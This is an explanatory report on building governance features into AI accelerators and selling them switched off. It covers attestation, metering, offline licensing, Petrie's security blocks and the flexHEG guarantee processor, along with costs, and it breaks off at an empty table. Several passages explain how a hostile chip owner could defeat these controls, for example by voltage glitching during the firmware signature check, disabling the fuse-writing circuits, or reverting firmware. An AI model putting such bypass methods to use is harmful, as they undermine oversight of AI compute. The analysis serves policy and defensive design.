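# Selling AI chips with governance features built in but switched off

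## What it means to sell an AI chip with a governance feature switched off

An AI accelerator is a chip made for training and running AI models in data centres. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100, are the best-known examples. Researchers and policy institutes have proposed adding hardware to these chips that would let a government, or several governments together, check or limit what the chips do. Under some proposals, the manufacturer would build this hardware in now and sell the chips with it switched off. It would stay off until a regulator or an international agreement called for it.

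Chips attract this attention because they are physical and scarce, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts high-end AI chips at less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023. A few companies dominate their design and fabrication, and the United States already uses this bottleneck through export controls, which are administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Those controls act mainly at the moment of sale. Once a chip had left the country, neither the exporter nor the Commerce Department had a reliable way of knowing who held it, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

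### Firmware, keys and fuses

Every AI chip runs firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and manages its basic functions. Whoever controls the firmware controls most of what the chip can do, so manufacturers protect it with digital signatures. The manufacturer signs each firmware release with a private key that it keeps. The chip carries the matching public key, which can check a signature but not produce one.

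The root of trust is the small protected part of the chip that holds its keys and checks its firmware's signature at start-up. If the signature is wrong, the firmware does not load. This works only if nobody can swap the keys later, so chip makers store them in fuses, which are on-chip elements that can be changed only once. The factory writes a key or a setting by blowing a pattern of fuses. According to Ansari's (2026) survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Nvidia fuses keys onto the H100 at manufacture, and the start-up firmware check relies on them.

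### Attestation, metering and licensing

A governance feature is hardware or firmware that lets someone verify, measure or restrict a chip's use. Most proposals combine a few basic functions.

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, firmware or configuration, which others can check. The checker sends the chip a fresh random number, which prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The chip signs that number, together with a fingerprint of its firmware, using a private key that only that chip holds, and the checker compares the signature with the manufacturer's records. Attestation could help with export inspections. In one case that CNAS recounts, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. An inspector who returned with a list of chip identities could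 use attestation to check whether the same chips were still there.

Metering is a tamper-resistant count of the work a chip has done. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the government had to take their figures on trust. If a chip sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, a round number chosen for illustration, it performs about 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> in 90 days, so a training run at the threshold would occupy about 32,000 chips for that long. Checking the developer's figure would mean adding up the counts from all of those chips, and the owner would have to be unable to wind any of them back. The H100 has counters for operations, memory traffic and power, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari judges them the weakest basis for metering against a hostile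 owner. The chip's count also has to be reported in a form that outsiders will believe. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a design for governing AI agents, has the chip attest to its metered totals and restricts budgets to quantities that hardware can count, such as operations or running time.

A licensing feature lets a chip run, or run at full capability, only while it holds a valid signed permission. The usual version is offline licensing, in which the chip checks the permission itself and needs no network connection. The permission can carry a budget of work, an expiry date or both. Write *B* for the budget, *T* for the expiry date and *C(t)* for the work metered since the licence began. The chip then runs at time *t* only while

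*C(t) < B* and *t < T*.

The first condition needs a trustworthy meter, and the second needs a clock that the owner cannot set back. If either condition fails, the chip stops or slows down. In a scheme from the research institute RAND, which Ansari summarises, it slows to 1 per cent of its normal performance. An expiring licence would deal with the Malaysian case more bluntly than attestation. Nobody would need to find the smuggled chips, because their licences would run out and the regulator would not renew them. One of several designs for the check, by James Petrie, spreads thousands of small licence-checking blocks across the chip.

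### What counts as dormant

A dormant feature is present in a chip at sale and has no effect by default, but an authorised party can activate it later. Activation means making the feature take effect on a chip already sold. For example, a dormant licensing feature would leave the factory as finished circuitry and firmware, set to "no licence required". The buyer would run the chip at full speed for years, until the chip received a signed instruction and its root of trust verified it. From then on, the chip would need a licence.

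A meter that counts silently from the chip's first day slows nothing down, but it can still affect the buyer, because activating the feature could expose years of past work. For a buyer to accept that the feature is dormant, the designer has to start the count at activation or make the earlier record unreadable.

Companies already sell chips with some functions switched off. RAND compared its licensing scheme with Intel On Demand, a product Intel uses to control access to features of its chips. But Intel's customers gain a function when they activate a feature, while the owner of an AI chip with a dormant licence check could lose one if the check is activated. Nearly all the difficulties with the idea come from this difference.

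A feature that is active from the first day does not meet the second condition. For example, the H100 checks its firmware every time it starts, so there is nothing left to activate. Such a check still matters to governance, because restrictions are much harder to remove from a chip that loads only signed firmware.

An opt-in service is harder to classify. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that can verify the identity and location of its data-centre GPUs, began as software that customers could choose whether to install. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought this made it a weak barrier to smuggling. The attestation hardware it uses was already in the chips at sale and could be used later, so the service meets the three conditions if they are read loosely. It fails the requirement that activation be "authorised", because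 the owner decides whether to use an opt-in service, whereas the decision to activate a dormant feature belongs to someone else, acting under a law, a contract or a treaty. The same chip can move from one category to the other, and Nvidia has since made the service compulsory for specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

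Some governance features arrive after sale by software alone. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) sets out a minimal form of offline licensing that a firmware update could deliver, potentially within a year, to existing chips with certain fairly common security features. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described Nvidia's location check, before its release, as an optional update that would use security functions already in the hardware and estimate a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. These cases fail the first condition, because the chips left the factory with a root of trust but without the licence or location check. The better test is whether the specific function was there on the day of sale, such as a counter that the owner cannot reset or logic that blocks work without a licence. If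 updatable firmware were enough, almost every modern accelerator would count as dormant and the word would be useless. A software-only feature can reach chips already in the field, but it has only as much protection as those chips already have.

Of the related concepts, an undisclosed backdoor is the hardest to distinguish from a dormant governance feature. Both are present at sale, do nothing by default and can be activated later, and their circuits may be identical. But the buyer of a dormant feature can learn before paying that it exists, what it would do and who may switch it on, and whoever switches it on has a public mandate. The definition should therefore include disclosure as part of what "authorised" means. If a scheme kept its activation rules secret, a customer could reasonably call the feature a backdoor.

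### Where the idea comes from

The proposals grew out of export control. When BIS tightened its rules on AI chips in October 2023, it asked for hardware-based solutions that could limit the training of large AI models, and indicated that chips with such solutions might be exempt from the controls. A 2024 RAND working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed two, offline licensing and a "fixed set", in which a chip can communicate at high speed only with a group of chips authorised in advance. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip if its firmware was out of date, or if it lacked an up-to-date licence where a rule required one. The report was also early in describing dormancy, stating plainly that governments need not use the features as soon as they have mandated them.

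A group around the British research agency ARIA then turned from export control to agreements between states. Its August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, required that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without new hardware. The second requirement suits chips sold with the feature switched off, since a chip that can accept rules later can also start with none.

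*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the fuller version. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" between it and the outside world. The chip's owner could use this processor to prove claims about a workload, such as an upper limit on the computation that went into a model. Enforcing rules is optional, and anyone from the owner to a quorum of states could have the power to set them. The report also suggests that the processor could require a firmware update every three months or so and block the chip without one. A chip sold with that requirement would not be dormant even if no rules had been set, because its owner would depend from the start on someone else to sign the updates.

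The memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms and still classed on-chip metering, the flexHEG design and hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without working prototypes.

### The argument over building early

The case for dormancy is mostly about lead times. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequately secure mechanisms. Ansari, citing the same work, adds another four years before enough of the world's chips would carry them. A government that started only when it had an agreement to enforce would therefore wait roughly five and a half to eight years, and the agreement might well have collapsed by then. Political demand can change much faster. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*,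 observed that two years before they wrote, there had been no apparent need for an international AI safety summit or national AI safety institutes. O'Gara and colleagues argue that the sensible response is to create tools now that governments "can choose to use (or not use)" later. Dormancy extends this idea from research to finished chips. It also lets a legislature settle the engineering question before the much harder question of when to restrict anyone.

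The objections to this approach concern cost, security and trust. Buyers would pay for engineering and protective hardware that may never be used. The protection would also have to be far better than what is normal today, since CNAS notes that commercial security features are not typically designed to resist a well-resourced attacker who has the chip in hand. Such an attacker would have years to practise on a dormant feature before it first matters. Anyone who stole the activation keys could disrupt data centres in many countries. Trust may be the hardest problem because dormancy makes it worse. Buyers would have to guess what restrictions a future government might impose, whereas they can judge a restriction already in force. Petrie and colleagues acknowledged the worry that owners would have to install arbitrarily restrictive rules, and suggested letting every chip return to a permanent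 minimal rule set. Nvidia rejects the whole approach. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned the company about whether they do.

### What ships today

Attestation hardware is already on the market, including in Nvidia's H100. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that in the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, Fleet Intelligence uses cryptographic attestation to confirm that components are authentic and their configuration is intact. AMD advertises firmware checks at start-up, hardware-based device identity and attestation across its Instinct MI350 series. Both companies sell these functions as security for the customer, to show that a GPU is genuine and runs only trusted firmware.

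There is less evidence about other makers. According to CNAS, Google remotely verifies that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised, but that general statement does not establish what its own TPU accelerators contain. CNAS names AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia as leading firms whose chips have many of the necessary functions. It does not name Huawei, the Chinese maker of the Ascend accelerators, but that omission does not show whether Huawei's chips have those functions.

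No chipmaker has publicly announced a dormant licensing feature in an AI accelerator, and no outside researcher is publicly known to have found one. That is weaker evidence of absence than it would be for an active feature, which owners would notice as soon as it slowed or stopped a chip.

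## Choosing which features to build in and how to hold them inactive

The designer of the first dormant licensing feature would have to decide early which circuits to include, because circuits cannot be added to a chip after it leaves the factory. The designer would also have to decide what keeps the feature off. That choice determines who can switch the feature on, whether anyone can switch it off again, and how much an unwilling owner can do to prevent activation.

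### What has to be in the silicon

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, a 2024 paper by James Petrie, describes how firmware can enforce licences on a chip's use. A regulator issues each licence as a small signed file containing the chip's device ID, a licence ID and a number of clock cycles. The firmware accepts the file only if the device ID matches, the licence ID is higher than any it has accepted before, and the signature is valid under the regulator's public key, which is built into the firmware. It then records the licence ID and lets the chip run. Once the chip has used its licensed cycles, it stops until it receives another licence. Petrie's example licence grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last about eight days at an illustrative clock speed of 1.5 GHz.

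The scheme still depends on parts that must already be in the chip. Without a root of trust that rejects unsigned or outdated firmware, the owner could load a version with no licence check. The chip also needs memory that the owner cannot restore to an earlier state, since doing so would let the owner reuse a licence. Petrie suggests recording used licences in spare fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. If each eight-day licence burned one fuse, a chip would need about 240 over five years. Larger licences would use fewer fuses, but a refusal to renew would then take longer to have any effect.

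For attestation, the essential part is the device's private key. The manufacturer has to install it, or record the matching public key, before the chip leaves its hands. A chip could generate a key later, but a remote checker couldn't distinguish that key from one made by software imitating the chip. The contents of the signed statement are much easier to change. For example, the 2024 paper suggests that firmware could add the lowest firmware version the chip will still accept, so that a regulator could confirm that the owner has not kept the ability to return to older firmware.

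Metering depends on where the counters are. O'Gara and colleagues list quantities a licensing scheme could count, including uses of the arithmetic units, memory traffic, traffic between chips, energy and clock cycles. Later firmware can set which counters the chip reads and how it combines them, but it cannot add a counter where no circuit exists. Firmware also offers little protection if the owner can alter the signals that a counter receives.

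Licensing is less clear-cut, because the 2024 design shows that firmware alone can stop a chip. Building the licence requirement into silicon makes it harder to remove. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the most common physical attack on firmware checks is to replace the firmware and then disturb the chip's voltage at the exact moment when the root of trust checks the signature. On a chip without protection against this, the check can wrongly pass, and the licence requirement disappears with the original firmware. Gating logic, meaning circuits that hold back part of the chip's work until a licence arrives, would remain after the firmware was replaced.

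| Feature | Has to be in the chip at manufacture | Can arrive later as firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Device key and root of trust | The contents of the signed statement, location checks |
| Metering | Counters that the owner cannot reset, secure memory for the totals | The choice of counters, the way they are combined and reported |
| Licensing | Secure memory for used licences; gating logic, if the check has to survive physical attack | Licence format, renewal rules, the regulator's public key, a basic licence check |

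Some hardware can also be added after sale. Petrie and Aarne favour the network interface controller, the component that connects an accelerator to the rest of the cluster. Data-centre operators can already swap it for another maker's version, and the traffic between servers passes through it. Adding new circuits inside the accelerator takes much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add them to all leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier development. That makes 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work, which overlaps with the range that follows from CNAS's estimates.

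### What to build first

None of these papers ranks the parts of a scheme that starts switched off, but their requirements suggest an order. A part deserves early investment if nobody can add it later, several different policies could use it, and it doesn't affect the owner while inactive.

The device key and the root of trust come first on all three counts. Leading chips largely have them already, and *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* infers from Nvidia's description of the H100's firmware checks that the chip also has the secure memory that licensing requires. It is unknown how much of that memory is free. The remaining work is mostly ensuring that a chip can attest to the settings that matter for governance, above all whether a dormant feature is on or off.

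Spare secure memory should come next, along with a clock and a random number generator that the owner cannot manipulate. These parts are small and do nothing on their own. The memory would store meter totals and activation settings, and it would help prevent licences from being reused. If a designer left out a few hundred fuses to save space, the chip could have nowhere to record that a feature is on when someone tries to activate it years later.

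Trustworthy counters are a little less certain a choice, because the designer has to guess what regulators will want to count. O'Gara and colleagues note that changes in training methods could shift which measurements matter, and see value in tracking several at once, which also makes tampering harder. The clock-cycle count in Petrie's 2024 design is enough for deciding whether a chip may run, but it reveals little about what the chip was doing.

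Gating logic is the lowest priority for most schemes. It is the only one of these parts designed to stop the owner's work, and a fault could stop that work by accident. Firmware also offers a weaker substitute. Gating logic deserves higher priority if the scheme has to withstand an owner who openly defies it and can attack chips in a laboratory. A firmware check may not survive those attacks, and gating logic has to be built into the chip years before anyone needs it.

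O'Gara and colleagues consider approaches that need significant changes to accelerators less promising than those that fit existing chips, because the stock of chips without governance features grows every month. That is a strong reason not to delay a firmware scheme until gating logic is ready, but a weaker reason not to add fuses and counters to a design that a manufacturer is about to produce anyway.

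### Four ways to hold a feature inactive

**An unburnt fuse** can hold a complete feature inactive. The chip bypasses the feature as long as the fuse is intact, and burning the fuse activates it permanently. The root of trust should burn the fuse only after verifying a signed instruction, since otherwise anyone with access to the circuit board could activate the feature. Burning a fuse takes a higher voltage than normal operation, so the owner can still prevent activation by cutting off that supply. A designer who wants to be able to turn the feature off later, for instance when an agreement lapses, has to include a second fuse that permanently disables it.

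A manufacturer can hold a feature inactive by building its circuits into the chip but shipping no firmware that uses them. Activating the feature then requires a new firmware release, which only the holder of the firmware-signing key can produce. In practice that is the manufacturer, so a government would have to act through the company. The owner can undo the activation by reloading the previous release, until the chip's minimum firmware version rises past it. After that, only another signed release can remove the feature. An outsider can use attestation to confirm which firmware is running, but not what a future release, which may not have been written yet, would make the circuits do.

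**An uninstalled authoriser key.** The circuits and firmware are ready, but the slot for the authoriser's public key is empty. Without a key the chip cannot verify any licence, so the designer has to specify that an empty slot means unrestricted use. This approach suits a treaty body that does not exist yet, because it can create its key years after the chips are sold. Its weakness is that whoever fills the slot becomes the authoriser. The chip must therefore accept only a signed key, and it can check the signature only with a key that the manufacturer installed earlier. This means that someone must still decide in advance who will appoint the authoriser. Activation is permanent if the new key goes into fuses and reversible if it goes into firmware. Checking is fairly easy, since a public key is not secret and a chip can attest to whether the slot is empty.

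One option is to run the feature from the first day but give the chip a signed permission that contains no restrictions. The authoriser activates restrictions later by issuing narrower permissions. This works only if the original permission expires, because an owner with a permanent one has no reason to replace it. The authoriser can return to unrestricted permissions at any time. An outsider can read the current permission but cannot know what the next one will contain.

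| Held inactive by | Who can activate it | Can activation be undone? | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unburnt fuse | Whoever can sign the instruction to burn it | No, unless a second fuse retires the feature | The state of the fuse, if attestation covers it |
| Missing firmware | The manufacturer | Yes, by a later release, and at first by the owner | The firmware now running, but not the next release |
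| Uninstalled authoriser key | Whoever may approve the new key | Only if the key is in firmware | Whether the slot is empty, or whose key is in it |
| Permission that allows everything | The authoriser, once the old permission expires | Yes, by issuing a broad permission again | The current terms, but not future ones |

The table leaves out the chip's owner, who may matter more than anyone in it. Petrie and colleagues observe that the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the chip, and so could block any signal telling it to stop. An owner who expects restrictions can likewise refuse an instruction to burn a fuse, a firmware release or a new key, and keep running the chip as sold. Only an expiring permission, which lapses unless someone renews it, takes effect without any action by the owner. But it makes the owner dependent on the authoriser from the start, even while the restriction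 is inactive.

This conflict has no technical solution. If a chip needs nothing from outside to keep working, its owner can isolate it and the governance features will never activate. A designer can only choose a compromise between the buyer's independence and the authoriser's control. For example, a first permission lasting four years would make the buyer independent for that time, but the authoriser would have no means of stopping an unwilling owner until it expired.

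The conflict matters much less for attestation and metering. Petrie and Aarne explain that voluntary updates are enough when the goal is to verify what a chip has done, because each signed statement shows which set of checks it covers. An owner who refuses the update cannot produce the new proof, and the checker will notice. It is therefore acceptable to hold those features inactive by leaving out the firmware or leaving a key slot empty. A licensing feature held inactive in the same way would restrict only owners willing to accept the update.

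### Petrie's off-switch, step by step

The firmware scheme of 2024 has one licence check for the whole chip, so an attacker has to defeat it only once. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes thousands of separate checks instead. Each is a small circuit called a security block, and 10,000 of them would occupy only about half a per cent of the area of an H100-sized chip. Each block controls a simple function that the chip needs to work. Petrie's minimal example is a switch that sends a packet of data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1.

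Each block goes through the same steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and the function it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once. Other circuits collect the nonces from all the blocks and pass them out of the chip, and the owner forwards them to the authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that particular nonce with its private key and sends it back.
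4. The block checks the signature and the nonce. If both are correct, it adds a specified amount to its usage allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with each operation that the block lets through. At zero the block halts its function until it receives another licence.

If part of the chip routes data wrongly, the whole computation fails. An attacker would therefore have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them. The circuits that carry the nonces and licences need much less protection, since tampering with them could stop a licence from arriving but not create a valid one.

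The random nonces prevent old licences from being reused. Suppose a million chips had 1,000 blocks each, and each block received two licences a day for five years. The authoriser would sign about 3.7 × 10<sup>12</sup> licences. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> values, so the chance that a new nonce would match an old licence is around 10<sup>-26</sup>. (Petrie gives 10<sup>-25</sup>, apparently because of a multiplication error, but the difference doesn't matter in practice.) Since this protection depends on good random numbers, Petrie suggests adding other kinds of blocks. Some would build each nonce from a block ID and a counter held in fuses. Others would avoid public-key cryptography, or cryptography altogether, so that no single mathematical discovery could unlock the chip.

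Petrie also puts the authoriser's public key into the wiring of each block. If the factory wrote the key into fuses after manufacture instead, someone could install the wrong one by mistake or on purpose. The drawback is that nobody can replace the key later, whereas the 2024 design keeps the regulator's key in firmware, so a new release can change it.

The two designs also differ in when an authoriser can issue licences. Under the 2024 firmware scheme, the regulator can sign several in advance for the chip to store, and Petrie worried that owners would stockpile them. Nobody can stockpile licences for the security blocks, because each licence must be issued for a nonce that the block has already generated. The newer design is much harder to bypass, but it has not been built and cannot be added to chips already sold. Petrie estimated that the firmware scheme would take three months to reach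 a proof of concept and six to reach something more robust.

### Why the off-switch is hard to sell switched off

Petrie does not propose selling chips with their security blocks inactive. The difficulties that follow are an analysis of his design, not his own claims.

The most basic problem is that the allowance starts at zero, so a chip with no licences does not run at all, whereas a dormant product should run freely. The manufacturer could not solve this by shipping a permanent licence with the chip, because the licence must match a nonce that the block generates only when the customer turns the chip on. A firmware-licensed chip could at least ship with a supply of signed licences.

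The simplest repair would be a global setting, such as one fuse that makes every block let all work through while the chip is dormant. After activation, however, an attacker could return the whole chip to its dormant state by changing that fuse, or the wire that carries its value, without defeating the thousands of individual blocks. The setting would therefore bring back the single point of failure that Petrie introduced the blocks to remove.

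Giving every block its own fuse would avoid this weakness, because once all the fuses were burnt, an attacker would again have to deal with the blocks one by one. But this redundancy protects the chip only after activation. Before then, the owner only has to stop the fuses from being burnt. Petrie expects several blocks to share a circuit that supplies the higher voltage for writing fuses. An owner could disable those shared circuits while the chip was dormant, which would leave their blocks permanently inactive. Ordinary operation would not reveal the tampering, since a dormant chip has no reason to burn a fuse. Dividing the chip into a hundred regions, each with its own setting, would be a compromise between one setting for the whole chip and one for each of thousands of blocks, but it would not remove this problem.

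The fourth way of holding a feature inactive is to leave the blocks active and have the authoriser approve every request automatically. This preserves the full strength of the design, but the buyer would need an answer from the authoriser every time a chip lost power, because the allowance returns to zero. A very large allowance would not solve this problem, and it would delay activation, since a chip with plenty left could continue until someone turned it off. Licences lasting a few days, as Petrie suggests, would keep the delay short but make the buyer constantly dependent on the authoriser.

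The last of these is probably the only arrangement worth its complexity. A designer who needs thousands of independent checks expects a determined attacker, who could easily avoid those checks if able to keep a fuse intact. A designer who wants real independence for the buyer would do better with the 2024 firmware scheme, because its licence check can stay out of the firmware until activation, although protection is weaker afterwards.

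### The flexHEG guarantee processor

The flexHEG design puts control in one well-protected component, the guarantee processor, which would ideally have an open-source design that outsiders can inspect. Petrie and Aarne's most robust version adds an "interlock", the only path for data and instructions into the AI chip. The guarantee processor can use the interlock to monitor or stop traffic, and it can also encrypt data leaving the enclosure and decide which other chips can read it. Outsiders therefore do not have to trust the AI chip's internal workings.

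The position on the data path is especially useful for metering, because a training run spreads its work over many chips that constantly exchange results. Petrie and Aarne sketch a way to count the total:

- Each interlock starts a session with a new ID and a count of zero, after a power cycle has cleared the chip's memory.
- Whenever it sends data to another chip, it attaches a log listing every chip that has contributed and how many operations each has done.
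- The receiving interlock adds any new entries to its own log. For a chip already listed, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends it back. If each chip kept a single running total, A would add the 3,000 that B reported to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Keeping separate entries for A and B gives the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators exchange. But the method assumes that each interlock can count its own chip's operations, whether from counters, power readings or the code being run. A guarantee processor in a replaceable network card would still benefit from good counters in the accelerator.

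A flexHEG can operate in two configurations. In the verification-only configuration, the processor signs claims about the chip's work but never stops the chip, and the owner decides whether to show the claims to anyone. Petrie and colleagues argue that this configuration gives governments no coercive power they did not already have. In the rule-enforcing configuration, the processor blocks work that breaks the rules in the firmware. The rules might cap the size of a training run or require a licence for the largest ones. If they require a licence for all use, the processor works as a remote off-switch.

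Verification and rule enforcement need different hardware, so a manufacturer can't sell a chip for verification only and add enforcement later through firmware. An enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough for verification, because an inspector will eventually see them, but enforcement needs an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an attacker can reach the processor. Enforcement hardware must also be able to stop the chip's work. A guarantee processor plugged into a spare slot, where it can read the chip's memory, may be able to check a claim but is poorly placed to block anything. A manufacturer that wants to keep enforcement available therefore has to build the enforcing version from the start and ship it with an empty set of rules.

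An empty rule set is far simpler to arrange than thousands of inactive security blocks, because all the rules are in one processor's firmware. However, the owner can still refuse the update that adds the rules. To address this, Petrie and Aarne propose a periodic licence that also specifies the oldest firmware version the chip may run, so this approach also relies on an expiring permission.

Petrie and colleagues describe a middle option, the binding commitment. An owner chooses to place a chip under a rule for a fixed period, cannot withdraw early, and can prove to others that the commitment exists. Rival states could have their companies make matching commitments. Since it is hard to make one chip's commitment conditional on another party's, the parties might take turns, each committing a small share of its chips at a time. This avoids the problem of the unwilling owner because the owner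 decides whether to activate the rule. For the same reason, it would not meet the definition of a dormant feature, and it cannot constrain an owner who never agrees.

In the original concept, by David Dalrymple, a co-author of the 2025 report, the first rule set would have permanently restricted later ones, for example by banning any rule that required chips to report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues now consider this infeasible, at least for early versions. It would require a formal language that could precisely define something like a "backdoor", and a bottom layer of firmware that was correct from the outset, because nobody could ever update it. A buyer of an early flexHEG with no rules would therefore have no technical guarantee about which rules might come later.

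### How mature the parts are

Ansari rated metering, flexHEG and hardware off-switches "requires R&D". He rated estimating a chip's location from communication delays "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering but no fundamental research. Periodic cryptographic licensing is also "near-term" if it builds on the security hardware already in commercial chips, but "requires R&D" if it has to withstand a hostile state with physical access. He rated requiring several parties to approve a training run cryptographically "speculative".

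Attestation also looks less mature for claims beyond a chip's identity and firmware. To prove what a workload did, a GPU has to run it in a protected environment that even the machine's owner cannot alter. Ansari, relying on a 2025 report, says this protection does not yet extend to workloads spread over several GPUs, and he rates it "requires R&D" for governance purposes. Designers will be able to rely on attestation to show that a dormant feature is off well before they can rely on it to describe a frontier training run.

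Ansari also compares three ways to build a meter. Petrie's security blocks provide redundancy but are exposed across the surface of the chip. The flexHEG processor is easier to enclose, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip by handling all its traffic. Existing performance counters are the cheapest and weakest option. Ansari suggests using the counters for domestic rules with cooperative companies and enclosed processors for international agreements. That division is sensible, but the security blocks don't fit well in a comparison of meters. Their allowance falls as the chip works and returns to zero when the power goes off, so it can limit future work but keeps no record of past work.

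These ratings come from a review of published proposals, not from tests, and much of the evidence on the newer designs comes from the people who proposed them. The ratings are still more cautious than the treaty plans that rely on the same hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four proposals include kill switches, four include on-chip verification and three include firmware-based offline licensing. Seven of the eight include at least one of these.

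Such an agreement could work even with immature hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten expect control to hold if on-chip verification leaves doubts, provided that every chip is in a monitored facility, because the operator can cut the power to the whole building. In those facilities, attestation and a firmware licence could reduce inspectors' work even if they were breakable. Gating logic in the silicon matters most for chips at sites unknown to inspectors. The owners of those chips are also the least likely to let an activation signal through, so a licensing feature for such chips would have to depend, from the day of sale, on a permission that expires.

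## What building in early costs and saves

However a governance feature is kept switched off, the manufacturer pays to include it on every chip, even those on which nobody ever activates it. The circuits seem cheap compared with the price of an AI accelerator, but lost sales could cost far more. The savings are harder to estimate because they depend on what a government would have had to do without the feature.

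### What the manufacturer pays for

Die area, the space that the added circuits take up on the chip, is the easiest cost to estimate. Petrie began with a compact signature-checking circuit of about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that makes 36,000, which he rounded up to 40,000 for a whole security block. He then put 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors:

*10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent.*

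*Methodology*, which explains how the research institute Epoch AI estimates chip sales, puts the production cost of Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, at about $6,400. Half a per cent of that is $32, a rough estimate of what the blocks would add. The actual cost is probably lower, since part of the $6,400 pays for memory and packaging, which the blocks would not enlarge.

Petrie's figure is a share of transistors, not a measured area. Memory cells pack more tightly than logic, so half a per cent of the transistors, all of them logic, could take up more than half a per cent of the chip. He also leaves out the circuits that carry random numbers out of the blocks and licences back in. Some of his alternative blocks need much more storage, and one kind uses 2,000 fuse bits per block to track daily licences over five years.

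A badly placed block would also slow the chip down, because each block controls something the chip needs to do. Petrie suggests putting the blocks where a small delay would not affect the chip's speed. If that failed and a $30,000 chip lost only 0.1 per cent of its speed, the buyer would lose about $30 of value, roughly the same as the cost of the area the blocks take up.

Adding area to a chip reduces the number that fit on each wafer. It also lowers the yield, the percentage of manufactured chips that work, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, the share without defects is *e*<sup>−*Ad*</sup>, where *A* is the chip's area and *d* the density of defects. For an illustrative chip of 8 square centimetres with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, adding 0.5 per cent to the area would raise the cost of each good chip by about 0.9 per cent. Manufacturers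 rescue many imperfect chips by switching off the faulty sections, but a fault in a security block would disable whatever the block controls. The factory could bypass faulty blocks, but attackers would look for the same bypass.

Design and verification are fixed costs, so the cost per chip depends on how many the company sells. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* says that designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer. Petrie expects that thousands of extra blocks could complicate the physical layout and that leading designers would have to do substantial work. He gives no price, but if the work cost $100 million, a figure chosen for illustration, it would add $20 to each of five million chips. Smaller companies would pay far more per chip. Epoch AI estimates that AMD sold about 210,000 MI300X accelerators in the first three quarters of 2024. The same $100 million spread over those chips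 would add almost $480 to each.

Installing keys costs little if the factory already writes a device key into every chip, as Nvidia does with the H100. It would cost more under Petrie's designs that avoid public-key cryptography. In one of them, each block holds 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows. Five million chips with a thousand such blocks each would need more than six terabytes of secrets, which the factory would have to write correctly and someone would have to guard for years.

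For as long as the chips last, even a feature that is switched off needs security patches, staff who can answer customers' questions about it, and secure storage for its keys. If the authoriser of an active off-switch lost every copy of the licence key, the chips would permanently stop working, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

Extra logic also brings a security risk. Petrie acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could stop legitimate work, though he thinks designers can control this risk with the methods they use for other components. If a flaw had a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanently disabling five million chips worth $30,000 each, the expected loss would be $150 million, or $30 a chip. Nobody knows the real probability, but even a very small one is enough to make the expected loss match the cost of the added silicon.

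None of these figures covers a flexHEG. Its separate processor and enclosure would presumably cost much more than security blocks that use about half a per cent of a chip's transistors. Petrie and colleagues say that early versions may have to compromise on security, but they don't estimate the cost of either early or later versions.

### Three courses

A government that may one day want to restrict AI chips can have manufacturers build in the governance features now and leave them switched off. It can instead rely on whatever restrictions firmware can impose on existing chips. Or it can wait until the need is clear, then order new hardware and replace the old.

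| Course | Cost before any need arises | Cost once it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
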